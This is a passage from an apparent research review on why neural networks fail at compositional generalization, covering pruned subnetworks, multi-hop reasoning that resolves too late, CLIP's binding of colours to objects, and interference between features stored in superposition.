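A network can score well without containing such a circuit. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained transformers to translate English into Japanese or into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". In the test sentences, such phrases described indirect objects ("gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

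Kumon and Yanaka then searched each trained model for a subnetwork that did better, by switching off some weights and leaving the others unchanged. In most layers, 50–70% of the weights remained.

| Task | Position of the phrase | Whole model correct (%) | Subnetwork correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Japanese | Subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formula | Indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
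| Logical formula | Subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

The whole models seem to contain better solutions than they use. However, the search used some of the unfamiliar sentences to decide which weights to switch off, so it may have built part of the solution, as the optimized edits to Alpaca-7B did. Kumon and Yanaka do cite evidence that this kind of search learns little by itself.

To see what the subnetworks rely on, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from every layer, so that a linear probe could no longer read it. Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end reduced accuracy almost to zero. Erasing only the information about phrases that describe indirect objects reduced it less, even on sentences that contain such phrases. A fully compositional solution should have needed that information, so they conclude that the subnetworks succeeded partly through a different solution.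 In translation, this other solution had formed after about 200 of the 500 passes through the training data, while the grammatical one kept improving.

When the phrase described the subject, erasing the information about direct objects raised the subnetwork's accuracy considerably, especially for logical formulas. That information, useful in the training sentences, reduced accuracy on the new ones.

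In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2026) gave networks pictures of a single coloured object on a black canvas, plus an instruction to move it left or up by six pixels. Two shapes, two colours and two directions make eight combinations, and training covered four of them. One network, which they had designed to copy whole rows and columns of pixels, got every new combination right. On a corresponding task with rotations instead of moves, it did not generalize meaningfully.

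The network's last layer shows where it copied each pixel from. A network with a concept of an object should move the object's pixels and leave the canvas alone. This one moved the object correctly but also moved much of the canvas, which makes no visible difference when the canvas is uniformly black. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that its success came from the built-in bias and not from reusable concepts. They are right that it had no reusable concept of an object, but it did have one reusable part, because the rule "shift everything up by six" applies to any shape and colour. The task's designers had intended a different rule, and this one didn't help with rotation.

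A convolutional network's failures on the same task were more informative. When the new combination was close to those in training, in nearly all of its errors the network moved the correct object in the wrong direction, using one that had accompanied that type of object in training.

### Compositional representations without compositional behaviour

Evidence from larger models seems at first to point the other way. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) fitted tensor products to the activations of seven large language models and found close matches. They also used the fitted vectors to edit activations in GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. For example, they took the activations for "The spy helped the clever poet", subtracted the vector for "clever" describing the object, and added the vector for "clever" describing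 the subject. The model then responded as if the sentence had been "The clever spy helped the poet". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model responded as intended 90.3% of the time on average.

These edits changed the activations of many words at once. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the activations of the word concerned, they could still replace it with another word almost as reliably, but they were much less successful at changing its position in the structure. An error about who did what to whom may therefore have no single location, even if an error about which word was present does.

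They also tested whether the models have a separate feature for every pairing, like "John-agent". They left some pairings of word and role out of the data used to fit the tensor products, then checked whether the fitted vectors predicted the models' activations for those pairings. The predictions were almost always well above chance. If each pairing had its own unrelated feature, the fitted vectors would have given no basis for predicting the omitted ones.

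Many networks with apparently compositional representations still fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Kim and Linzen in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional representations only for the combinations in its training data. Their own test is consistent with this, since they withheld pairings when fitting the vectors but not when training the models.

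They illustrate the idea with word2vec, an early program that learns a vector for each word. Its vectors are known for relationships such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. Suppose that man is (0, 1), woman is (0, −1) and king is (5, 1). Then queen should be about (5, −1). Word2vec is only a lookup table, and nothing in its design connects the entry for "queen" to the others. Training produces the pattern by adjusting each entry separately. If "queen" never occurred in the training text, its entry would not move from its arbitrary starting point to (5, −1). The table would look compositional to anyone who checked only the trained words, but it could not supply the correct vector for "queen".

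McCoy and colleagues offer this as a possibility in principle, and transformers are not lookup tables. The failure could also arise in a later part of the network. Kumon and Yanaka cite an earlier study by Yao and Koller, who probed the part of a network that processes the input sentence and found the grammatical knowledge the task required. Yao and Koller attributed the failure to the part that produces the output, which they said did not use that knowledge.

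### When the training data settle the answer

Some new combinations are unfair tests, because the training data do not determine the right answer. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely when the data do determine it. Two fragments of input are functionally equivalent if they have appeared in at least k of the same contexts and gave the same output in every context they shared. For example, if "a b" and "c d" give the same output before "e", they are equivalent for k = 1. A learner trained on "a b g" can then predict the output for "c d g" by swapping the fragments. A dataset's coverage is the set of all inputs that such swaps can connect to a training example.

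By this definition, the red square lies outside the coverage of red circles, blue circles and blue squares. The network has to accept a red circle but reject a blue one, so "red" and "blue" are not equivalent. It also has to accept a blue square but reject a blue circle, so "square" and "circle" are not equivalent either. No swap therefore leads to the red square. Similarly, "jump" in SCAN never leads to the same actions as "walk", so swaps alone can't justify treating the two words alike. People treat them alike because of what they already know about verbs.

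Chang and colleagues tested the idea on tasks of the form

output = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃),

where f₁ and f₂ are random functions, so that the data contain no other pattern to exploit. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch with 50 possible tokens. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, which is chance, however long they trained. Inside it, the models learned inputs with more shared contexts sooner. Their activations also formed tighter clusters for fragments with the same value of f₁, which suggests that this value had become a reusable part.

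The number of examples needed for full accuracy grows as n^c, where n is the number of tokens, c = 2.5 − 0.5/k, and k is the number of shared contexts. For two shared contexts, the formula gives c = 2.25, and Chang and colleagues measured 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires nearly five times as much data. Making the model about 20 times larger did not change this.

When x₂ also affects the last step directly, two fragments with the same value of f₁ are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. The model then represents that value separately for each x₂. After very long training on most of the possible combinations, one such model reached 96% accuracy but still showed no common representation of the value, so a search for that intermediate feature would find nothing.

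Coverage limits only learners that rely on swaps. Chang and colleagues point out that a model can go beyond it if an operation has a general property, such as giving the same result whichever order its inputs come in, or if the same operation occurs at several steps. Natural language has many such regularities, so a model need not fail outside the coverage.

### Where the fault lies

The only clearly faulty feature among these cases is the one that Tang and colleagues created by swapping positions, which they could do because the circuit already had the correct label. The usual repair test also works only if the network has a correct value, because it sets the feature to that value. A SCAN network that learned "jump" only as a complete command may have no such value for "jump" inside "jump twice". Such a network never learned "jump" as a reusable part, and the remedy that worked was to train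 it differently. Calling its "jump" feature faulty would be misleading, because the feature works for the one use it was trained on.

Kumon and Yanaka's result with grammatical subjects is the best candidate for a faulty combination, because information about direct objects helped in familiar sentences and hurt in new ones. But they erased that information from every layer, so they did not isolate a particular pair of features. Their result with indirect objects is harder to classify. Switching off a third to a half of a model's weights may repair the failure, but it does not identify a specific cause.

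The convolutional network's errors look more like misweighting. The type of object seems to have acted as a cue for the direction, much as the background did for birds, and outweighed the instruction. Reducing the object's influence on the direction would test this, provided that the network represents the two separately. A single feature for "this object moving up" would leave no weight between object and direction to correct.

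Researchers could use the tensor products to calculate the vector that "hedgehog" should have as an object, substitute it for the network's own vector, and check whether the network then produces the correct meaning. If it does, the fault was in how the network represented "hedgehog" as an object. If it doesn't, but the same edit works for words that appeared as objects in training, the fault more likely lies in the later steps.

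## Correct intermediate results that are misplaced or arrive too late

A network can compute a correct intermediate result and still give a wrong answer because the result never reaches the part of the network that needs it. This can easily happen in a transformer, which runs its layers in a fixed order, once per token. An attention head in layer 12 can copy only what the layers before it have written at its own or earlier positions. If a correct feature first appears in layer 18, or at a position the head does not attend to, the head cannot use it.

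A model could complete "The birth year of the author of 1984 is" in two steps, from the title to George Orwell and then from Orwell to 1903. Suppose it computes "Orwell" at the position of the title, heads in layers 12 to 14 copy the name to the last position, and layers 15 to 20 turn it into "1903". This works if "Orwell" appears in layer 9, but if it appears in layer 18, the heads have already copied whatever was there before, perhaps only "famous novel". Copying "Orwell" later may not help, since the weights that link Orwell to 1903 may lie in layers that have already run. A model that first writes "The author is George Orwell" avoids the problem, because the name becomes part of the input and passes through every layer.

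A model can work out the meaning of a word too late to use it in its answer. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, give the example of a man who goes fishing and walks over to the bank. If the model processes a question about the bank before it has worked out from the fishing that this is a riverbank, it may answer that he can use a cash machine there. When they inserted unrelated sentences into such prompts, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 fell sharply, and the right sense of the word took more layers to emerge. They then blocked attention to parts of the prompt, five layers at a time. Blocking the clue to the word's meaning lowered accuracy and blocking the unrelated sentences raised it, but only in about the first half of the layers.

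### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed two-step questions even when they could answer each step separately. They called this the compositionality gap:

gap = 1 − (cases with both steps and the combined question right) / (cases with both steps right)

Suppose a model can name who wrote each of 50 books and give each writer's birth year. If it gives the correct birth year for only 30 of the books when given just the title, the gap is 40%.

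*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but did not shrink between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that reason in writing before they answer had smaller gaps: 18% for o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. Frontier models have since become better at answering such questions without written steps.

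The gap rules out a missing fact as the explanation, but it does not show that "Orwell" came too late, because a model may not use "Orwell" at all. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to see which words score highest. When a small Llama 3 model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite typically appeared before the Spanish word, as with "authentic" and "auténtico" for "bogus". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared with no detectable sign of the director.

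The model could answer correctly by either route, and across tasks the presence of an intermediate answer was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). Which route it took was related to the geometry of its word vectors. Someone who searched a failed run for "Orwell" and found nothing might therefore be looking for a step the model does not normally take.

### Feeding a later result back

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested the timing explanation on six models from the Llama and Pythia families. Their questions included "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose intermediate answer is John Lennon. They removed questions that a model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". To read the intermediate answer, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into another prompt that leads the model to describe it. If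 the model then writes about John Lennon, the activation contains information about him.

The intermediate answer was readable at the end of "the performer of Imagine" or the equivalent phrase in 41–78% of cases, mostly in early layers. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, it was readable in 46% of cases whether the final answer was right or wrong, but it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. Biran and colleagues first detected information moving from the end of that phrase to the last position at layer 10.2 on average in right answers and layer 7.5 in wrong ones. In the errors, then, the transfer typically began before the intermediate answer was readable. In two of the six models, however, the intermediate answer appeared slightly earlier in wrong answers than in right ones.

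They then tried to repair the errors by back-patching. They recorded an activation in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer, which gave the model more layers to finish the computation. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and the position. The inserted activation came from the model's own run on the same question, so it contained no outside information. A successful repair therefore suggests that the facts were intact and the order of the steps was the problem.

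However, Biran and colleagues counted an error as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. With that many attempts, some right answers could be luck. Inserting activations from unrelated questions instead would show how often that happens. Back-patching is also not yet a practical way to fix errors, because nobody can tell in advance which pair will work.

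In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether models take the steps in order. For four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer was readable at the subject's position only from layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal in two-step questions. They propose that models recall many related facts at once from the words of the question, and that later attention layers pick out the answer. On this view, a model fails because it recalls the later facts too weakly or does not pick out the right one, and back-patching helps by strengthening the recall.

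The success of back-patching doesn't show whether the intermediate answer was too late or too weak, since a second pass through the same layers could make it stronger as well as earlier. One test would be to amplify the answer in the layer where it first appears. If that corrects the error, the answer was too weak. If that fails but inserting the answer in an earlier layer at its ordinary strength works, it was too late.

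### Facts that a model can state but not use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a better-controlled repair, for facts that models learn by fine-tuning. For example, after a model learns that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan, it can state her country. But when asked for the head of state of her country, it often names the head of state of her old one.

Shi tested two Qwen models and one Llama model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, and they already knew 86–91% of the facts needed for the second step. Yet they answered only 30% of 213 two-step questions correctly, compared with 51–54% when the same chains used the original facts.

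To find where the second step reads the country, Shi took the original model's activation for a country name, such as "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the end of a phrase like "her country of citizenship". This helped in early-to-middle layers (2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B) but not in late ones. Ordinary fine-tuning had barely changed the activation at this position. Near the end of the layers where the second step reads the country, the activation was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions.

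Replacing that one activation in the fine-tuned models raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, and to 35–51% in the other two. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%. Shi also trained models so that the activation did match the new country. Putting the old country back lowered their accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

The new fact and the second step were therefore both intact, but the transfer between them failed because fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" without putting "Japan" where the second step reads it. This evidence is stronger than that from back-patching, because the model produces the inserted activation in ordinary reading, the controls rule out a general effect of disturbing the model, and the reverse edit brings the failure back. When Shi added a training term that pulls the activation towards the one the model ordinarily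 produces when reading the new country, the three models answered 62–71% of the two-step questions correctly.

Facts learned by fine-tuning may be a special case. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models fail to combine two invented facts learned this way but can succeed when one of the facts is natural. However, Shi saw a similar problem with some facts that Qwen2.5 already had. Retraining the model on the first fact with the extra term added no new information but raised accuracy on two-step questions from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

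*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion that models learn to combine facts as their activations for the same person or thing gradually become alike in different contexts. Throughout training, the researchers took the activation for an intermediate answer from a one-step question, inserted it into a two-step question, and tracked how often this worked.

### Recall across languages

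A model may also find the right answer in one language and fail to express it in another. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-3B in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish for facts such as the main religion of Thailand. It got 21.3% right. The logit lens suggested that correct answers form in three stages. First, the English word for what the question asks about, such as "religion", reaches the last position around layer 16. Then the English answer, "Buddhism", becomes the leading candidate around layer 21. Finally, layers 22 to 27 convert it into the language of the question.

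In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared but the model did not convert it properly. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never became the leading candidate, so the failure came earlier.

The model could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked directly. Lu and colleagues therefore computed the difference between the model's average activations on translation prompts and on factual questions, and added this vector at layer 21. The share of correct English answers that the model translated correctly rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. They used the same vector for every question and every language, so it could not have supplied the answers. In many of these cases, then, the model had the English answer and could translate it, but the question had not sufficiently engaged the translating components. Some of the remaining failures may be gaps in vocabulary, since the model could not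 translate every answer even when asked directly.

The earlier failures are harder to describe as a correct result in the wrong place, because the correct result never clearly appears. At layer 16, the word for what the question asks about was the leading candidate in 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of non-English prompts. When Lu and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts with five worked examples and inserted the average into layer 3, both that word and the English answer appeared more often, which suggests that the recall mechanism was present but underused.

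Together the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by 37.6 points in the weakest language. Fine-tuning and putting five worked examples in the prompt both did better overall. All this evidence comes from one small model and ten kinds of fact.

### Colours and objects in CLIP

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a vector called an embedding. CLIP judges how well a caption fits an image by how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. It often fails to tell "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere". In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 50–56% of the time on three sets of artificial scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

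The embeddings seem to record which colour belongs to which shape, so a lack of that information probably doesn't explain the failure. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear probe for each kind of object to read its colour from the embedding of a two-object scene. On simple shapes in eight colours, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text, compared with 12% for guessing, even for pairings of colour and object that were absent from their training data.

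The proper baseline is higher than chance, because probes scored 66% for images and 85% for text even on encoders deliberately trained to ignore which colour went with which object. Probes on real CLIP embeddings do better, so the embeddings do seem to contain the pairings, but the margin for text is only 15 points.

A small example shows how both embeddings can contain the pairing while their comparison loses it. Let the first number in each embedding stand for the list of colours and shapes, which is the same for both captions. The image encoder records the pairing in the second number, and the text encoder records it in the third:

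| Input | Embedding | Match with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a red cube and a blue sphere | (1, 1, 0) | |
| "Red cube and blue sphere" | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| "Blue cube and red sphere" | (1, 0, −1) | 1 |

The match is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. The captions tie because the third number of each text embedding records the pairing, and the image has a zero there. If we move that number into second place, the captions become (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), with matches of 2 and 0.

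Koishigarina and colleagues learned a transformation of this kind. They left both encoders unchanged and trained a single matrix, applied to the text embeddings, using captions with swapped colours as wrong answers. Accuracy on test scenes of the simple shapes rose from 58% to 95%. The cosine similarity between the directions that the probes used for images and for text rose from 0.20 to 0.75. So the failure was mainly in comparing the image and text embeddings. CLIP's training probably never corrected this because the wrong captions in ordinary training data rarely differ from the right one only in how they pair attributes with objects.

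The repair is similar to retraining the last layer of a classifier, and it also needs examples that the original training lacked. It worked less well on photographs. On one test with swapped captions, it raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, about the same as after retraining the whole model on such captions. In artificial scenes, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, so the image encoder itself seems to lose some of the pairings when scenes are crowded.

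### Missing connections

Researchers can sometimes redescribe a missing connection between two parts of a network as a faulty feature, although a connection is not a feature. In Shi's experiment, if we count "country" as a separate feature at each layer and position, the one that the second step reads is faulty because it has the wrong value. If we ask only whether the model represents the new country anywhere, the feature is sound and the fault is in passing it to the second step. Counting by location is more useful here because it predicts which edits will work.

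This redescription does not work for CLIP on simple scenes, where both encoders seem to have the right information. Neither feature is simply misweighted, because no fixed push towards one caption would be right for every image. The match should depend on whether the pairing in the image agrees with the pairing in the text, which requires an interaction between the two. The red square failed because of an unwanted interaction of −4, whereas in the CLIP example the interaction is 0 and should be positive. The fault is still in how correct features combine, but researchers can't find it by looking for an unusually strong interaction.

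It is also hard to decide which absence caused a failure. If plants die because nobody watered them, we blame the gardener rather than the neighbours because watering was the gardener's job. A network lacks almost every connection it could have had, so blaming a missing one requires a rule for which connections should exist. Shi proposes such a rule, that training on a fact must produce the representation that later steps use. The rule is testable because inserting that representation should repair the failure, while inserting a different one should not.

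Training cannot connect layer 18 back to layer 12 in an ordinary transformer, but a different design can. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) cites work in which letting lower layers attend to higher ones improved answers to multi-step questions. The paper itself studies the Ouro models, which run the same layers several times, so a result that comes late in one loop is available to the early layers in the next. For the question about *1984*, a developer could add such a loop, train the model to produce "Orwell" sooner, or store Orwell's birth year in later layers as well. Each change could repair the failure, and each suggests a different cause: the architecture, the late feature or the location of the stored fact.

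## Interference between features that share directions

A network can store two features correctly and still misread both when they occur together. This can happen in superposition, because the features' directions overlap. The activations h are roughly the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The simplest way for a later layer to read feature i is to multiply h by aᵢ, number by number, and add up the products. A direction multiplied by itself gives 1, and two different directions give the cosine of the angle between them, so the result is

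reading of i = zᵢ + Σ zⱼ cos(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all other features j.

The first term is the correct value and the rest is interference. Features at right angles have a cosine of 0 and do not interfere. A negative cosine makes a feature look weaker than it is, and a positive one makes it look stronger.

Suppose that "red" has the direction (1, 0) and "square" has (−0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is −0.6. A later layer treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. Each feature reads 1.0 when it is alone. A red square gives the activations (0.4, 0.8), so "red" reads 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and "square" also reads 0.4, both below the threshold. A network that accepts anything it reads as red or square would accept red circles and blue squares but reject red squares, which is the failure from the earlier example.

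Training may never correct this interference, because the two features may seldom or never occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, both are active on only 0.01%. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) describes this as quadratically rare. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on data in which certain pairs of features tended to occur together. Those pairs ended up at right angles, while the angles between other features varied from one training run to the next. Training seems to remove interference mainly where it would cause errors on the training data, so features that did not occur together in training can end up at angles where they interfere.

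Some interference is useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words in a passage. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" partly aligned, so the presence of one word raised the reading for the other, which is usually correct because the two tend to appear together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of overlap structural rather than incidental. But Prieto and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks when words occur together in different patterns than in training. For example, in a passage about Christmas in July, "December" would normally be absent and so would not raise the reading for "Christmas".

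### What a better reader could recover

The red square's activations are enough to recover both features, since only strengths of 1 and 1 produce (0.4, 0.8). A later layer could recover "red" by reading along (1, 0.75) instead of (1, 0). This gives 1 for the "red" direction and −0.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for the "square" direction, so the reading for a red square is 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove more generally that a feature's reading direction has to be nearly at right angles to the directions in which the network stores the other features, but the stored directions can be almost parallel to each other.

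Noise limits how far this works. The reading direction (1, 0.75) has length 1.25, so an error in the activations can shift the reading by up to 1.25 times the error's size. If the cosine between the two features' directions were −0.99, the reading direction would need a length of about 7 and could magnify errors sevenfold. Garg and colleagues also show that if all stored and reading directions have length 1 and the readings are accurate, the directions of different features must be nearly at right angles to each other.

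When there are more features than dimensions, a direction used to read one feature generally picks up some of the others too. Exact recovery may still be possible if few features are active at once. The standard method in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, picks the combination of features with the smallest total strength among those that would produce the observed activations. For suitable feature directions, this recovers the features exactly if there is no noise. But it requires a search for each input, which no fixed weighted sum can replace.

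A linear method, which can use only weighted sums, needs many more dimensions to read the features than the nonlinear method does. With m features of which k are active, the number of dimensions needed grows as k ln(m/k) for the nonlinear method and at least as fast as (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) for a linear one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to a million features with 100 active. The nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear one about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096.

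These counts are only a rough guide, because both formulas leave out a constant, which the calculation sets to 1. The formulas also assume that the reader must handle every possible set of 100 features. A trained network only has to handle the sets that occur in its training data, so it can do well on those with far fewer dimensions and still misread unfamiliar sets. Garg and colleagues report that adding a threshold to a linear reader, as a neuron does, barely helps. Several layers in sequence could come closer to the ideal method.

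In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what must be true of a network if a linear readout trained on some combinations of concepts gets all the others right. For concepts with two values each, they prove that the representation must be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changing different concepts must move it in perpendicular directions.

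This result is compatible with the one about almost parallel directions because their requirements differ. Garg and colleagues require only that a good readout exists, while Uselis and colleagues require training to find one from any permitted sample of combinations and to produce the same predicted probabilities each time, which they admit is an idealization. They found that CLIP and similar image models partly have the predicted structure, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations.

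### Predicting failures from angles

If overlapping directions cause failures, researchers should be able to find risky combinations by measuring angles, before they run the model on any of them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this with an interference score for each combination C:

interference(C) = max over i in S of (1/|S|) Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all j in S other than i,

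where S is the set of directions that represent the concepts in C and |S| is their number. For three directions with cosines of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the direction that overlaps most with the others has a total of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the score is 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

Nobody has a list of the true feature directions in a real model, so Lu and colleagues used whole activations from inputs that contain each concept. These activations also reflect irrelevant properties, such as the prompt's format. To reduce this effect in language models, they first subtracted the average activation for prompts of the same kind.

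They began with small transformers trained on 4–80% of the commands in SCAN, a set of artificial commands that networks translate into actions. For each word, such as "jump", they averaged the activations across contexts. Commands with higher scores failed more often in nearly every model that made a reasonable number of errors, though the relationship was modest, with the strongest correlation between score and correctness at −0.28. The relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts. In 11 of 13 models, errors were also more closely related to the score than to how often the words or their pairings appeared in training.

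Another control used 75 models trained on identical data from different random starting points. For each model, Lu and colleagues compared how well its own scores and those of the other 74 models predicted its failures. Ranked from worst predictor to best, a model's own scores came 42nd on average, compared with 38th expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but small, so most of what the score captures may be common to all models trained on the same data, with only a little due to the geometry of a particular model.

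For two-step questions, they used Khandelwal and Pavlick's dataset and kept only the questions for which a model could answer each step separately. To score "the birth year of the author of 1984", they compared the activations for "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell". In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855 across bins of questions with similar scores, but averaging within bins hides the variation between individual questions. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.21, so the score explains about 4% of the variation in correctness.

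They also tested whether a model can recall facts in ten languages. For each fact, they compared the activation for the English version with the directions along which text in the target language varies most. The table shows how well the score ranked likely failures above likely successes. A perfect ranking would get 1, and a random one would get the model's failure rate on average.

| Task | Model | Ranking by score | Random ranking |
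|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Facts in Japanese | Llama-2-7B | 0.412 | 0.398 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.226 | 0.237 |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the score beat a random ranking in all ten languages, with the largest gain in Dutch and the smallest in Korean. It also beat a random ranking in 19 of 20 tests on two other models, all except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, although the gain for Japanese in Llama-2-7B could be chance. After seeing the Chinese result, Lu and colleagues suggested that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, recalls some facts directly in Chinese, so the angle between an English fact and the Chinese directions doesn't matter.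 The logit lens could test this explanation. If it is right, Qwen's middle layers should show fewer English answers on Chinese questions than on questions in other languages.

A developer who can translate only some test questions could start with those that have the highest scores. The method still requires some testing, because the researchers ran 10% of the combined inputs to choose which layer to measure. Without the subtraction step, the correlation for individual two-step questions in Llama-3.2-3B changed from −0.21 to +0.18, because question types differed in both their range of scores and their accuracy. For the two other models, an algorithm chose the groups of prompts, and the ranking still worked.

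The results are weaker evidence that interference causes the failures. A whole activation contains many features, and two activations can be similar because the questions share a topic or ask for similar things. Either similarity might correlate with difficulty for reasons unrelated to misreading. The failures on two-step questions could also occur because intermediate answers appear too late, which the score does not rule out.

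The score also ignores the sign of the cosine. In the red-square example, a cosine of +0.6 would raise both readings to 1.6, and neither feature would be missed. Positive overlap instead makes absent features look present. Lu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that features that tend to exclude each other in training get negative cosines, so a score that kept the sign might predict missed features better. In OLMo and Qwen, the trend broke slightly among the tenth of two-step questions with the highest scores, and the researchers suggest that some of this overlap may be helpful.

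Another objection is that almost parallel features can be read correctly along other directions. Lu and colleagues reply that a real network probably doesn't use the ideal reading directions. They prove that if its directions are slightly off, the upper limit on the error rises with the overlap between active features. This shows that overlap can make errors larger, but not that it does so in these models. To test that, researchers have to change the angles between features and see whether the failures change.

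### Experiments that reduce the overlap

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) changed the angles between feature directions in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They inserted an SAE with 65,536 features halfway through the model, so that the later layers received only its output. They trained the SAE with a penalty on overlap between its directions, then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems with the SAE in place.

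To test the result, they swapped the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved a word problem. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions with no penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy did not change significantly. Two other measures of side effects improved at the strongest penalty but got worse at weaker ones.

Less overlap therefore seems to make deliberate edits more reliable. Miller and colleagues did not test whether less overlap also helps the model handle new combinations of concepts. Their models are well suited to testing this, because researchers could compare failures on two-step questions with and without the penalty. If interference causes many of these failures, the model with less overlap should fail less often.

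More direct evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person would still classify them correctly but a network misclassifies them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. An attacker can activate many features that overlap slightly with a target feature. For example, if 200 features each have a strength of 0.06 and a cosine of 0.05 with the target, each adds only 0.003 to the target's reading, but together they add 0.6, enough to push it past a threshold of 0.5. Ordinary inputs would almost never activate that set of features.

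*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks become more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they store more features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis found the same with a stronger attack on networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. They also showed that training a network on adversarial examples reduced its superposition.

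In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the reverse effect, that training against attacks reduces superposition, and they could test it only indirectly. They found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-trained versions more accurately, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the vulnerability superposition causes without a way to control it in real networks.

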